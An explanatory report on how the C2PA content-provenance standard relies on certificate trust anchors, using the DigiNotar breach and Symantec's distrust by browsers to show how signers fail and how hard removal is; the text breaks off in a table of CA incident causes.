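# What certificate authority failures predict about trust anchors for AI content provenance

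## What is a trust anchor, and how does signed media provenance depend on one?

Content provenance is the record of which device or program made a piece of media and what happened to it afterwards. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, has published a technical standard for such records since December 2021. Under the standard, a camera, an editing program or an AI image service writes a short account of what it did to a file, signs the account and attaches it to the file. C2PA calls this signed record a manifest, or Content Credentials when addressing the public. Software on the viewer's side, called a validator, checks the signature and reports the result.

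A signature helps a viewer only if they have some reason to trust the signer. C2PA borrowed its way of providing that reason from the web, where a limited number of organisations called certificate authorities (CAs) vouch for everyone else, and each browser carries a list of the CAs it accepts. Over the web system's roughly three decades, attackers have broken into CAs and CAs have violated their own rules, so there is a good deal of evidence about how it fails. How much of that evidence applies to media depends on how the two systems work.

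### Keys, certificates and anchors

A public-key signature depends on a pair of numbers that a computer generates together. The signer keeps one, the private key, secret and gives the other, the public key, to anyone who asks. To sign a message m, software computes a hash H(m), a short fingerprint of fixed length (32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256 function) that is very different if even one bit of m changes. It then combines the hash with the private key to produce a signature s. Anyone can check the signature by running Verify(public key, H(m), s), which is designed to succeed only if someone with the private key signed exactly that message.

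The check ties a message to a key but doesn't establish whose key it is, since anyone can generate a key pair and attach a famous name to it. To link keys to names, a CA issues certificates, which are signed statements that a particular public key belongs to a particular name between two dates.

When someone visits a bank at bank.example, the bank's server sends the browser a certificate for that name, along with a certificate for the intermediate CA that issued it. The browser checks that the name matches the address and that today falls within the certificate's validity period. The server proves that it holds the matching private key by signing data from the current connection. The browser then uses the intermediate CA's public key to check the signature on the bank's certificate, and a root CA's public key to check the signature on the intermediate CA's certificate. The root CA's own certificate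 was already in the browser before the visit. This certificate is the trust anchor, which the browser accepts without further proof because the browser maker's root program (the staff who decide which CAs the software trusts) put it there. The path from the bank's certificate through the intermediate CA's to the anchor is called the chain of trust.

The browser cannot tell from this procedure whether the CA issued the certificate to the right party. If a CA issues a certificate for bank.example to a thief, the signatures verify just as they would for the bank. Choosing a careful CA does little to protect the bank's visitors, because browsers generally accept a certificate for any name from any CA on the list, including the least careful one.

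C2PA uses the same certificate format as the web, X.509, and the same kind of chain. In a white paper answering common questions about the standard, C2PA (2025) defends this as established practice, already used in browsers and signed PDFs. But C2PA keeps its own list of trust anchors instead of borrowing the browsers' list, because it considers media provenance a different problem that needs its own control over who may issue certificates.

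### One generated image, from signing to checking

Suppose a user asks an AI image service for a picture of a flooded street, and the service returns a JPEG file with a manifest inside. C2PA calls the service the claim generator. The steps below follow version 2.3 of C2PA's specification, *Content Credentials*; version 2.4 came out in April 2026.

The service first writes assertions, which are labelled statements about the file. Every manifest for a new picture needs at least two. One lists actions, in this case "created", and includes a digitalSourceType field that marks the picture as the output of an AI system. The service can add other assertions, such as a thumbnail or the user's prompt.

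The other required assertion is the hard binding, a hash of the file's bytes that ties this manifest to this picture. The manifest usually sits inside the file, so writing the hash into it would change the file's hash. The service therefore reserves space in the file for the manifest, excludes that space from the hash, and fills it in afterwards.

Such gaps can also hold other data, such as the GPS data in photographs from Google's Pixel 10 Pro. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, an independent security study, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) changed the location in a signed photograph without breaking the signature. A validator that C2PA had certified then displayed the false location. The specification attributes a location to the signer only when the signer has copied it into an assertion of its own, but a person looking at a pin on a map is unlikely to know that.

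Once the assertions are ready, the service assembles the claim, which lists each assertion with its hash and names the product that made the claim. The list is divided into "created" and "gathered" assertions. The signer takes responsibility for the created assertions but not for the gathered ones, such as a caption that the user typed.

The service then signs the claim with its private key. If someone edits an assertion, it no longer matches its hash in the claim, and changing the hash to match invalidates the signature. The service includes its own certificate and those of any intermediate CAs with the signature, but normally leaves out the root certificate, which the validator should already have.

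In the last step, the service sends a hash of the finished signature to a time-stamping authority (TSA), a third party that returns a signed statement that the signature existed at a given moment. The specification recommends this step but does not require it. Without a time-stamp, a manifest stops being valid when the signer's certificate expires. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from an Arizona Secretary of State pilot project that passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, though nobody had changed the file. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates.

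When the picture reaches a viewer, the validator works through roughly these checks, which C2PA sets out in the same specification:

1. It finds the active manifest, the last one in the file, and the claim inside it.
2. It checks the TSA's signature on the time-stamp, and whether the TSA's certificate leads back to an anchor the validator accepts for time-stamping. If either fails, the validator ignores the time-stamp and uses today's date instead.
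3. It builds a chain from the image service's certificate to an anchor it accepts for signers.
4. It verifies the signature on the claim, using the public key in the service's certificate.
5. It confirms that the signing time falls within the validity period of the certificates in the chain, and looks for evidence of revocation (a CA's declaration that a certificate is no longer good), though an online query is optional.
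6. It recalculates the hashes of the assertions and of the picture, and compares them with the signed ones.

### Valid is not the same as Trusted

The specification sorts manifests into three states, each of which includes the requirements of the one before. A manifest is Well-Formed if its contents follow the format's rules. It is Valid if, also, nobody has altered it since signing, the signature verifies, the signing time fits the certificate, and the validator has found no revocation. It is Trusted if the signer's certificate also leads back to an anchor on the validator's list.

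Signed media moves from Valid to Trusted only if its signing certificate links to an accepted trust anchor. A forger can set up a private CA in an afternoon, issue a certificate to a made-up "camera" with a well-known maker's name, and sign a fabricated photograph. The hashes and signature will match, so only the missing link to an accepted anchor reveals the forgery.

The C2PA specification is slightly inconsistent about whether a Valid manifest must chain to a trust anchor. Its definition of Valid does not mention the trust list, but its validation procedure requires a validator to reject a claim if it finds no chain to an anchor, even before checking the signature. Read literally, the procedure would mean that no manifest could be Valid but untrusted. A widely available C2PA library for Rust keeps the distinction, returning Invalid, Valid or Trusted, according to Docs.rs' *Enum ValidationState*.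 The picture itself is separately labelled a "valid asset" if its hash matches and its manifest is either Valid or Trusted. The word "valid" on a website may therefore give users very little information about who signed.

Validators keep two separate lists of trust anchors, according to *Trust lists* by the Content Authenticity Initiative, which began at Adobe and maintains open-source tools for the C2PA standard. The C2PA Trust List holds anchors that issue certificates to cameras, apps and AI services. The TSA Trust List holds anchors that issue certificates to time-stamping authorities, which the initiative compares to notaries. Authority to attest the time therefore doesn't give a company authority to attest where a picture came from.

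Whether a signature counts as trusted depends on the lists a validator uses, so two validators that both work correctly can give different results for the same file. Every validator must include C2PA's anchors but may add others, and users may add their own. An older interim list, which C2PA froze on 1 January 2026, remains in use for legacy files. The Content Authenticity Initiative says its public Verify tool has not yet moved from that list to the new ones.

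### What the certificate vouches for

A website certificate confirms only that a key belongs to whoever controls a particular address. Version 2.0 of the C2PA standard, from January 2024, changed what a media certificate covers. From that version on, the term "actor" "no longer represents humans and organisations", and C2PA set up its trust list for certificates issued to hardware and software. C2PA's security guidance also bases trust on the identity of the claim generator, which means the product.

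According to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the CA SSL.com, an applicant for a certificate first needs a letter from C2PA confirming that its product has passed the conformance program, C2PA's scheme for approving products and CAs. SSL.com then checks that the company behind the product legally exists and is operating. The certificate also records a security level for the product, according to C2PA. Nobody in this procedure examines the people who will use the product or the pictures it will sign. A creator who wants their own name in the provenance record needs an extension to the standard, such as the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion*.

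The certificate does not show that the scene is genuine either. C2PA says in its public explainer that provenance alone cannot establish whether content is true or accurate. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a 2026 review, says that verification can show that a signed assertion has not changed, but cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. For example, a real camera pointed at a staged flood produces a Trusted manifest in which every statement is accurate.

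An honest manifest on the AI picture of the flooded street is useful to anyone willing to keep it. Someone who wants to pass the picture off as news will remove it, which takes no skill. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip manifests. That person would rather have a Trusted manifest stating that a camera took the picture, and to get one they need a signer on the trust list to fail.

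### How signers fail

Signers can fail in different ways, and the available remedies depend on the type of failure. A compromised signer is one whose key or systems an attacker controls. A negligent signer breaks its own rules, whether or not an attacker is involved. A deceived signer works as designed but signs false input. Each type of failure can occur at the CA or at a device or service the CA has certified.

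| Failure | At the CA | At the certified device or service |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised | An attacker issues certificates in the names of real products | An attacker signs any file as that product |
| Negligent | The CA issues certificates without making the checks it promised | The maker guards its keys badly, or its AI service leaves out the AI marking |
| Deceived | An impostor persuades the CA to issue a certificate in someone else's name | A camera signs an AI picture that someone has fed to it |

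C2PA lists several attacks among the threats it considered. An attacker might steal a signing key by breaking into a signing service or taking the hardware. An impostor might trick a CA into accepting a false identity. Someone might open a camera and inject data between the lens and the processor, so the camera signs a scene it never captured.

Adam Horshack demonstrated a way to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI image, Golaszewski and colleagues report, and Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. A forger may therefore not need to steal a key. The case also shows that the rows of the table can overlap. A camera that signs a picture from outside has been deceived, but one could also argue that its maker should have prevented this before asking for a certificate.

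The columns differ in how far the damage can spread. A stolen camera key lets the thief sign as that camera, or as every camera that shares the key. A thief who controls a CA can create new signers at will, under names that viewers already know. Time-stamping authorities belong in the right-hand column because they also hold certificates from a CA, and a false statement from one would misstate when a file was signed.

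In all six cells, the hashes can match, the signatures can verify and the chain can end at an accepted anchor even though someone in the chain has vouched for something false. A validator can therefore report "Trusted" for a file that deserves no trust. To correct this, somebody has to notice the failure, and somebody else needs both the authority and the technical means to stop validators from accepting the signer, which may also have signed many legitimate files.

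## What happened when an attacker took over DigiNotar?

In the summer of 2011 an intruder gained control of every server that DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, used to issue certificates. The intruder made false certificates for Google, Skype, the CIA and dozens of other names. Someone then used one of them to intercept the traffic of Google users in Iran for most of August. DigiNotar had known about the break-in since July and had told neither the browser makers nor the Dutch government, which ran many of its online services on DigiNotar certificates. By the end of September the company was bankrupt.

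Most of what is known comes from Fox-IT, a security firm that DigiNotar hired on 30 August. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), by Fox-IT's chief executive, gave a first account after less than a week's work. A year later, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) gave a fuller one, based on about 400 disk images from 265 systems. It became public only at the end of October 2012 (Threatpost, *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers*, 2012). The details below follow *Black Tulip* unless stated otherwise.

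### From a web server to the signing keys

DigiNotar's physical security was good. The CA servers were in a room behind interlocking doors, a hand scanner and a PIN pad. The private keys were stored in hardware security modules, devices that sign on request and never release a key unencrypted. The servers and modules were on a part of the network with no direct connection to the Internet.

The intruder got in on 17 June through two public web servers that ran an outdated version of DotNetNuke, a website-building package with known security holes. According to the Dutch trade magazine Computable, an Amsterdam court later found that security experts had warned the company's former owners in 2009 about old DotNetNuke versions. From the web servers the intruder reached a database server in the office network, apparently with a password stored in a configuration file, and spent the next two weeks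 working inwards. On 1 July they reached the CA servers through remote-desktop sessions tunnelled over the port for encrypted web traffic. Prins found that all the CA servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single administrator password, weak enough to crack by brute force, opened them all.

The hardware modules did not prevent the forgeries, because the intruder could use an active key without taking it out of its module. Once an employee had activated a key with a smartcard, the CA software could have certificates signed automatically. Several of DigiNotar's CAs had to keep their keys active to sign a new certificate revocation list (CRL), the list of certificates they had withdrawn, at regular intervals, so the intruder had an opportunity to use those keys to issue forged certificates.

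The intruder's first attempts to generate false certificates, on 2 July, failed. On 10 July the intruder generated 283, including one for *.google.com, which covers Gmail and every other address directly under google.com. Another 124 followed on 18 July and 124 more on 20 July, for a total of 531. DigiNotar said the last batch duplicated the one before and never left its premises.

Someone calling themselves Comodohacker claimed responsibility and said the attack was retaliation against the Dutch government over the Srebrenica genocide (De Tomas Colatin, *DigiNotar (2011)*). Fox-IT traced several connections to Iran and found a script signed with a phrase that also appeared after an earlier attack on the CA Comodo. But the choice of victims fits surveillance better than revenge on the Dutch, and Prins concluded that the aim was probably to intercept private communications in Iran.

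### Why DigiNotar told nobody

DigiNotar had a daily automated test that compared the certificates its servers had issued with the customer records in its back office. The test might have exposed the forgeries within a day, but it was out of order. When staff got it working again on 19 July, they found certificates that matched no customer. According to Prins, they revoked 128 that day, 129 more on 21 July and another 75 on 27 July. An outside security firm delivered its findings on 27 July. By the end of the month DigiNotar believed it had contained the incident, even though it had learned on 28 July that someone in Iran had been checking the status of a forged certificate.

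Some of the false certificates were for Mozilla's own add-ons site, but DigiNotar did not tell Mozilla about them. Kathleen Wilson, who managed Mozilla's list of CAs, said so at the time in a forum exchange with Gutmann (Wilson and Gutmann, 2011). Two Dutch ministers made the same complaint in a letter to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)*, 2011). Their government got its first hint of trouble from the German government on 29 August.

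None of these accounts establishes why DigiNotar kept quiet. Its mistaken belief that the problem was over is part of the explanation. The law probably mattered too, since ministers were still promising a bill that would require companies to report such incidents. DigiNotar also had a commercial reason for silence, because a CA's business depends almost entirely on other people's trust in it. Dutch prosecutors looked into possible criminal negligence over the slow disclosure, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*.

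Comodo had shown a few months earlier that a CA could report a break-in and remain trusted. In March 2011 an attacker used a Comodo partner's account to obtain nine false certificates for Google, Yahoo, Skype and others. Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011) records that Comodo caught the attack almost immediately through an internal check. Comodo told the browser makers, who blocked the nine certificates and left Comodo's trust anchors in place. Some people thought this too lenient, but one commenter on Mozilla's blog replied that removing Comodo would only teach other CAs to hide their mistakes.

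### How a browser exposed the forgery

From 4 August the attackers redirected large numbers of people in Iran who were trying to reach Google, probably by feeding false entries to the servers that translate website names into network addresses. Most of the users' browsers accepted the forged *.google.com certificate because it led back to DigiNotar's trust anchor. The attackers could then read a user's mail, copy the cookie that kept the user logged in, and reset passwords on other services such as Facebook.

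Many browsers also queried DigiNotar's status responder, a server that reports the status of individual certificates, to check whether this one was still good. Between 30 July and 29 August, the responder returned "good" 654,313 times, to 298,140 different network addresses. The number of people affected is uncertain, because many users can share one address and old browsers such as Internet Explorer 6 never sent these queries. For a month, DigiNotar's logs recorded queries about a serial number that matched nothing in its records, but nobody was looking for this evidence of the attack.

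Google's Chrome browser had an extra check for most Google sites that did not rely on DigiNotar's answer. *Public key pinning*, a May 2011 post on Google engineer Adam Langley's personal blog, ImperialViolet, had announced the check. From version 13, Chrome carried a built-in list of the keys it accepted for these sites. The keys belonged to Google's own CA and to VeriSign, Equifax and GeoTrust. If a certificate for one of the sites did not lead back to a listed key, Chrome blocked the page and gave the user no way to click through.

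On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted Chrome's warning on a Google support forum. Others reported the same thing, and on 29 August Google, Mozilla and Microsoft published notices. Hoogstraaten and colleagues credit Chrome's additional check with revealing the certificate. So does Chris Palmer of Google's Chrome team, who wrote in the mailing-list discussion *Diginotar broken arrow as a tour-de-force of PKI fail* (2011) that "it was certificate pinning that uncovered this whole mess". A participant in the same discussion complained that DigiNotar had passed its audits both before the break-in and after the break-in was discovered.

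This depended a good deal on luck, because Google made both the browser and the website under attack and so knew which keys to expect. Langley (2011) called built-in lists a "crappy, dangerous solution" that was possible only because Google could update Chrome so quickly. In comments on Google's *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011), several readers complained that US export rules prevented people in Iran from downloading Chrome.

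### Forgeries that nobody could list

A CA revokes a certificate by its serial number. DigiNotar revoked 332 certificates in three rounds in July, the same number that Fox-IT later recovered from the databases on the CA servers, so it seems to have revoked every forgery it could find. It missed the Google certificate because that certificate's serial number survived only in a deleted file. To revoke it on 29 August, staff had to create another certificate with the same serial number and revoke that.

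The other missing certificates were even harder to deal with. DigiNotar's CA software logged the name on each new certificate but not its serial number. Investigators never found certificates for 198 of the 531 forgeries in the logs, so they had no serial numbers to revoke for these. They also found 236 serial numbers that matched no certificate or log entry. Most of these may have belonged to forgeries, but a software error or an abandoned request could also have produced them.

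The logs were unreliable because DigiNotar kept them on the same servers that the intruder controlled. The intruder had deleted database records, and somebody had switched off logging for eight hours on 2 July on the server that issued government certificates. Hoogstraaten and colleagues also describe how the intruder could have issued certificates without leaving a trace, by backing up the databases and logs beforehand and restoring them afterwards. Investigators therefore could not treat a clean log as evidence that nothing had been forged, and even a suspicious entry was only weak evidence of forgery.

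Fox-IT became less confident about the extent of the damage as it learned more:

| | Interim report, September 2011 | Final report, August 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| False certificates | 531, with no indication of more | 531 identified, possibly more |
| CA servers | Intruder had access to all, but Fox-IT could not say whether they used all | All eight compromised |
| Addresses that met the false Google certificate | About 300,000 | 298,140 |
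| Share of these in Iran | Over 99% | 95% |
| Date DigiNotar detected the break-in | 19 June in the timeline, 19 July in the text | 19 July |

The June date appears to be a mistake, because the first forged certificate dates from 10 July. The ministers repeated the date in their letter, which made it look as if DigiNotar had stayed silent for ten weeks instead of six. The lower figure for Iran makes little difference, because most of the addresses outside Iran that Fox-IT sampled belonged to proxies and similar relay services, which people in Iran may have been using.

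### Why the whole anchor had to go

DigiNotar's status responder had been answering "good" about a certificate missing from the company's records. This was normal, because the standard of the time let a responder answer "good" about any certificate that the CA had not revoked, even one missing from the CA's records. A forged certificate would therefore pass the check until somebody found it and revoked it.

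On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar reversed the default. The responder now answered "good" only if a certificate's serial number was in the back-office records and had not been revoked. Otherwise it answered "revoked". This blocked forged certificates that nobody had found yet, provided that their serial numbers were not in the records and that the user's software queried the responder.

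DigiNotar's certificate status responder could not block a forgery that used a genuine certificate's serial number. Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought that DigiNotar's software might have allowed the intruder to copy everything in an existing certificate except the public key, including its dates. A status query contains the serial number but not the public key, so the responder would have returned "good" for the copy too. Revoking the serial number would also have revoked the genuine certificate. Even certificates that appeared to predate the break-in were therefore suspect. Fox-IT made one exception, for a CA that served payment terminals, because its smartcard had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout.

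The browser makers had already begun to remove DigiNotar's trust anchors. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* gives three reasons: DigiNotar had failed to notify anyone, nobody knew how many forged certificates existed, and attackers were using them. When a reader objected that the decision punished innocent customers, Daniel Veditz of Mozilla answered that nobody knew enough to block only the forged certificates. Mozilla considered relying on the dates on certificates, but a forger with a powerful enough certificate could have falsified them.

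Removing DigiNotar completely as a trust anchor proved difficult. Mozilla had to block DigiNotar's intermediate certificates as well as its root, because the intermediates would have remained trusted if another CA had also signed them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mozilla has distrust for DigiNotar certificates*. Van Straten (2011) pointed out in *Diginotar patch incompleet! Nu bevestigd door Microsoft* that Microsoft's first patches missed several DigiNotar roots. US-CERT announced that Adobe would also remove DigiNotar from its trust list for signed documents, which closely resembles C2PA's list for signed media.

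### The cost to the Dutch state

DigiNotar's certificates secured the Dutch tax office's website and DigiD, the login citizens use for government services. The government first told Mozilla that the break-in had not affected the government's own certificates, and asked for an exemption. Mozilla agreed, but withdrew the exemption within days when the government changed its assessment.

On the night of 2 to 3 September, the interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, announced that he could not guarantee the reliability of many government websites. Security Management's *Geen zekerheid over veiligheid overheidssites* reported that he kept them online because shutting them down would have been too disruptive. The state took over DigiNotar's operations the same night.

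The ministers' letter shows that they wanted time because connections between computers could fail if software makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates overnight. DigiNotar had issued tens of thousands of certificates, and many were used in automated connections, with no person there to dismiss a warning. Microsoft held back its update in the Netherlands at the government's request. DigiNotar revoked the last government certificates on 28 September, almost four weeks after the state had publicly withdrawn its trust in them.

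The Dutch telecoms regulator, OPTA, ended DigiNotar's registration as an issuer of legally binding signatures on 14 September, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. The state later claimed 8.7 million euros from the estate, Computable reported, but the trustee said there was no money to pay it. The trustee also challenged OPTA's decision, arguing that it was hasty and showed too little care for DigiNotar's customers. In a separate case, the Amsterdam court ordered the former owners to repay at least 3.4 million euros to Vasco, the American firm that had bought DigiNotar five months before the break-in began.

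Van der Meulen (2013), in *DigiNotar*, argues that a lack of oversight, attention to risk and planning to limit the damage turned a problem into a disaster. The government drew a similar lesson about planning. It said in a later letter (Tweede Kamer, 2012) that departments should use several certificate suppliers, or keep a spare certificate from a second supplier ready for critical systems.

### What the case predicts for other signing systems

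Much of this could happen to any organisation that routinely signs data. A hardware module stops an intruder from copying a key but does not control what the key signs. If an AI image service's module signs whatever the service's server submits, an intruder on that server can get any picture signed without stealing the key.

After such a break-in, a signer that kept its only records on the compromised machine cannot tell which signatures are false. It must then either leave some forgeries in circulation or withdraw all its signatures, including the honest ones. Hoogstraaten and colleagues recommend keeping logs on separate servers, if necessary behind a gateway that lets data through in only one direction. This works only if the intruder cannot sign without creating a log entry. In November 2011, Langley and a colleague went further in ImperialViolet's *Certificate Transparency* (2011), proposing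 public logs that anyone could inspect.

Forgeries are likely to be discovered when someone can compare them with independent knowledge of what the signer should have produced. Both checks that worked in this case relied on such knowledge. DigiNotar used its customer records, and Chrome used a list of Google keys. Heavy use also made the forgeries easier to detect, so an attacker who uses a false signature sparingly may never be caught. The status responder returned "good" for eight other unknown serial numbers, between one and 231 times each, and Fox-IT never found the certificates they belonged to.

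A signer that believes it has cleaned up after a break-in has little reason to disclose it, so a reporting requirement has to be in place beforehand, with penalties that outweigh the benefit of staying silent. Removing a signer will also take longer the more people depend on its legitimate signatures. The Dutch government asked for exemptions and delays even after an attack on some 300,000 IP addresses. Browser makers could still remove DigiNotar within about a week because it was small, but they could not have removed one of the largest CAs that quickly.

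## Why did browsers stop trusting Symantec, which had not been hacked?

Google and Mozilla removed Symantec, an American security company that owned one of the largest certificate businesses, in 2018. It had broken many rules over several years and had explained itself so slowly that they no longer had confidence in its certificates. Browser makers had removed DigiNotar because an attacker had forged certificates and somebody was using them. Symantec had no known break-in of that kind, and neither Google's nor Mozilla's account of the case names a victim.

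Symantec was much harder to remove than DigiNotar because of its size. It sold certificates under brands such as VeriSign, Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL. In January 2015 these certificates made up more than 30% of all valid web certificates, according to Google's March 2017 proposal for dealing with the company. The case is therefore good evidence of what happens when a signer is negligent and a large part of the web depends on it.

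### Test certificates for other companies' websites

Symantec's quality-assurance staff tested new features by ordering certificates through an automated tool. Company policy allowed this only for domains Symantec owned, but some of them requested certificates for other companies' domains, and the colleagues who should have stopped the requests approved them. One was an Extended Validation (EV) certificate for www.google.com. For EV certificates, a CA makes extra checks on the applicant, and browsers at the time displayed the company's name. Symantec recorded its EV certificates in public Certificate Transparency logs, where outsiders could find this one.

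Symantec's *Test Certificates Incident Final Report* (2015) first put the total at 23 test certificates, issued for Google, Opera and three other organisations. The company said it had reviewed more than 100,000 test certificates going back to 1995. Google's engineers then found several more using "only the Certificate Transparency logs and a few minutes of work" (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). Symantec reopened its investigation and found another 164 across 76 domains.

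It also found about 2,500 test certificates for unregistered domains. (Google gives 2,458 and Symantec 2,548, so one of them probably swapped two digits.) The Baseline Requirements, the rules that CAs and browser makers agree on in the CA/Browser Forum, had allowed such certificates until April 2014, but Symantec had not updated its policy when the rule changed.

Symantec argued that none of this had put anyone at risk, because its tool destroyed each private key as soon as it had requested the certificate. If so, an impostor could not have used the certificates, since a web server has to prove that it holds the matching key. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, which lists the company's failures and its replies, says instead that Symantec's staff would have had access to the keys. Google asked for an outside audit to settle the point and to check whether anyone could have tampered with Symantec's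 logs.

Sleevi was more worried that a CA could investigate itself after a warning and still not know how many certificates were affected. Google therefore required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016.

### Partners that issued in Symantec's name

On 19 January 2017, a message on Mozilla's security-policy mailing list drew attention to more doubtful certificates. *The start of the end for Symantec cert trust on Google's Chrome* (2017) reports that Andrew Ayer of the company SSLMate had found 108 of them. In nine cases the domain's owner did not know about the certificate, and in the other 99 nobody had properly checked who owned the domain.

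The investigation led to CrossCert, a Korean company that worked for Symantec as a registration authority, checking applicants on the CA's behalf. Symantec had also let four of its registration authorities (CrossCert, Certisign, Certsuperior and Certisur) issue certificates themselves, under Symantec's intermediate CAs. Anyone whose browser trusted Symantec was therefore also relying on these four companies, which they had probably never heard of. Mozilla noted that no rule forbade this, but the certificates did not show that a partner had issued them.

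Symantec's software flagged requests that appeared to break the rules, but CrossCert's employees could override the flags, and Symantec had no procedure for reviewing the overrides. Some of the resulting certificates contained domains that neither company controlled, and others had misspelt names or filler such as "test" where the applicant's details belonged. CrossCert also kept incomplete records of its telephone checks, so for some certificates nobody could establish whether it had made the calls.

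Three of the four partners had also issued EV certificates, although none had the required audit. Symantec noticed, rechecked the certificates and found them accurate, but it apparently did nothing technical to prevent a repeat, and it did not tell Mozilla.

One of Symantec's customers, the bank UniCredit, ran an intermediate CA that could issue certificates for any domain. UniCredit kept issuing certificates that broke the rules, and Symantec knew that the bank lacked a proper audit. Symantec eventually told UniCredit to stop issuing certificates, but let it keep running part of the service for some months to avoid disrupting its business. When UniCredit issued another certificate in October 2016, Symantec revoked the intermediate CA. Browser makers were soon weighing Symantec's own violations against the disruption that distrusting it would cause.

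### What 127 and 30,000 count

On 23 March 2017 Google wrote that an initial set of 127 misissued certificates had grown to "at least 30,000". Symantec called this exaggerated and misleading. The correct figure, it said, was "127 certificates – not 30,000", and they had harmed no consumers. (*Symantec deserves a certificate for shouting about Google*, a blog post on corporate communication, reproduces the full statement.)

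The smaller number covers certificates from CrossCert in which investigators had confirmed a specific fault. Google did not itemise the larger one, but it matches Mozilla's total for the whole partner program, which was more than 10,000 certificates from CrossCert and more than 20,000 from the other partners. Many of these were probably accurate. Google objected that Symantec had not adequately supervised the companies that did the checking.

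Google had a case for calling all 30,000 certificates misissued, because the rules cover how a CA checks an applicant as well as what the certificate contains. A certificate can therefore break the rules even if everything in it is true. But readers could easily have concluded that 30,000 websites had false certificates, which nobody had shown.

Symantec's figure was at best a minimum. Symantec promised to recheck all of CrossCert's certificates, but to recheck other partners' certificates only if it found that the original checks were deficient. For those partners it relied on their own logs, which Mozilla pointed out might also be unreliable. DigiNotar's investigators had a similar problem, because the records they needed came from the systems they were investigating.

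Symantec also complained that Google had singled it out, since every major CA had misissued certificates. Mozilla's list gives this some support. Other CAs had also accidentally issued certificates with an outdated hash function after the deadline for abandoning it. IdenTrust, like Symantec, had signed a certificate that made browsers trust the US government's entire internal certificate system, which did not meet the browsers' rules. Mozilla struck out an allegation about an insecure customer interface because it saw no compelling evidence that Symantec's denial was wrong. It also called Symantec's decision to close the whole partner program swift and comprehensive.

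Google said it stopped trusting Symantec because of its accumulated failures and how it had handled them. According to Google, full disclosure took more than a month, and Symantec explained how serious the problems were only in reply to specific questions.

### Twenty-one months to remove a large CA

Google considered removing Symantec at once but decided against it. It cited Symantec's market share and Mozilla data showing that Symantec certificates accounted for 42% of certificate checks in Firefox, though it added that busy websites inflated this figure. Some website owners needed one of Symantec's old brands because older devices recognised few others. A sudden removal would also have produced so many warnings that users might have learned to ignore them. Google expected users to blame the browser if only one browser maker acted.

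Google first planned for Chrome to accept only Symantec certificates below a maximum age, which would fall from 33 months to nine over six releases. Chrome would also stop displaying the names of companies that held Symantec EV certificates for at least a year. In the public discussion, one developer said the schedule made it hard to work out when a given site would break, and Ayer noticed that Google calculated the limit differently in its announcement and its technical document. When one site owner accused Google of hurting innocent customers to punish their supplier, another participant replied that trust in a CA is all or nothing.

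Someone else suggested warnings that grew more severe with each release. Sleevi answered that browsers would meanwhile keep sending cookies and other private data over connections protected by certificates that Google no longer trusted. Symantec supported shorter certificate lifetimes if they applied to the whole industry, according to iTnews' *Symantec slams Google's TLS cert penalty measures*.

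Google settled on a different plan in July, which Markham (2017), in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec*, forwarded to Mozilla's mailing list. It had three steps:

1. From 1 December 2017, an independent company would issue Symantec's new certificates on its own systems. Chrome would not trust certificates that Symantec's old systems issued after that date.
2. Chrome 66, scheduled for 17 April 2018, would reject certificates that Symantec had issued before 1 June 2016.
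3. Chrome 70, scheduled for 23 October 2018, would reject everything else from the old systems.

The second step used June 2016 as its cut-off because Symantec had been logging all its certificates since then. Outsiders could inspect the newer certificates, so it was less risky to leave them in use a little longer. The logging, a penalty for the test-certificate affair, let browser makers divide Symantec's certificates into more and less suspect groups, which DigiNotar's records had never allowed.

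Even so, the most suspect certificates remained trusted for almost 15 months after the message that began the investigation, and the full removal took 21 months. Google had first considered ending trust in the older certificates in August 2017, and Markham had proposed 1 December. Google thought October would give website owners too little notice, and it ruled out several later releases because many companies avoid changing their systems near year-end. It reserved the right to move faster if new risks appeared.

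According to Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Symantec chose its competitor DigiCert to run the new systems, then decided to sell DigiCert its whole certificate business instead of rebuilding its own systems. Mozilla adopted nearly the same timetable for Firefox. In the last step, Google extended the block to Chrome 70 users in stages and made it the default from Chrome 71, according to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*.

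The plan spared a few intermediate CAs under Symantec's roots that were run by other organisations and audited separately. Mozilla records that by April 2017 only Google and Apple were still in Symantec's program for customers with their own CAs. The exception had sound technical reasons, but it also meant that Google, which wrote the plan, had protected its own certificates.

Browsers could thus remove Symantec, but its size kept them from doing so quickly. Removal was easier because website owners could buy a replacement certificate from any other CA and because two major browser makers acted together. Media signers could also be hard to remove quickly from a trust list if a few phone makers and AI services produced most of the signed pictures.

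### How typical was Symantec?

*A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*, by Serrano, Hadan and Camp, catalogues 379 CA failures. They read more than 1,300 reports in Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker, and kept the 348 in which a CA was clearly at fault. The other 31 came from browser makers' security blogs and other sources they considered reliable. One incident dates from 2001 and the rest from 2008 to early February 2019. They classified each incident by type and cause, and noted whether the CA had reported it. An incident can involve one certificate or thousands, so the catalogue measures how often CAs made mistakes, not how many bad certificates they issued.

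Most of the incidents resemble Symantec's more than DigiNotar's. In 146 cases, or 39%, a certificate contained incorrect or badly formatted information. Another 39 involved faulty revocation services. Only 11 were break-ins at a CA or one of its partners, and nine of those happened in 2011. The main causes were as follows:

| Cause | Incidents | Reported by the CA itself |
|---|---|---|
| Software bugs | 91 | 24 |
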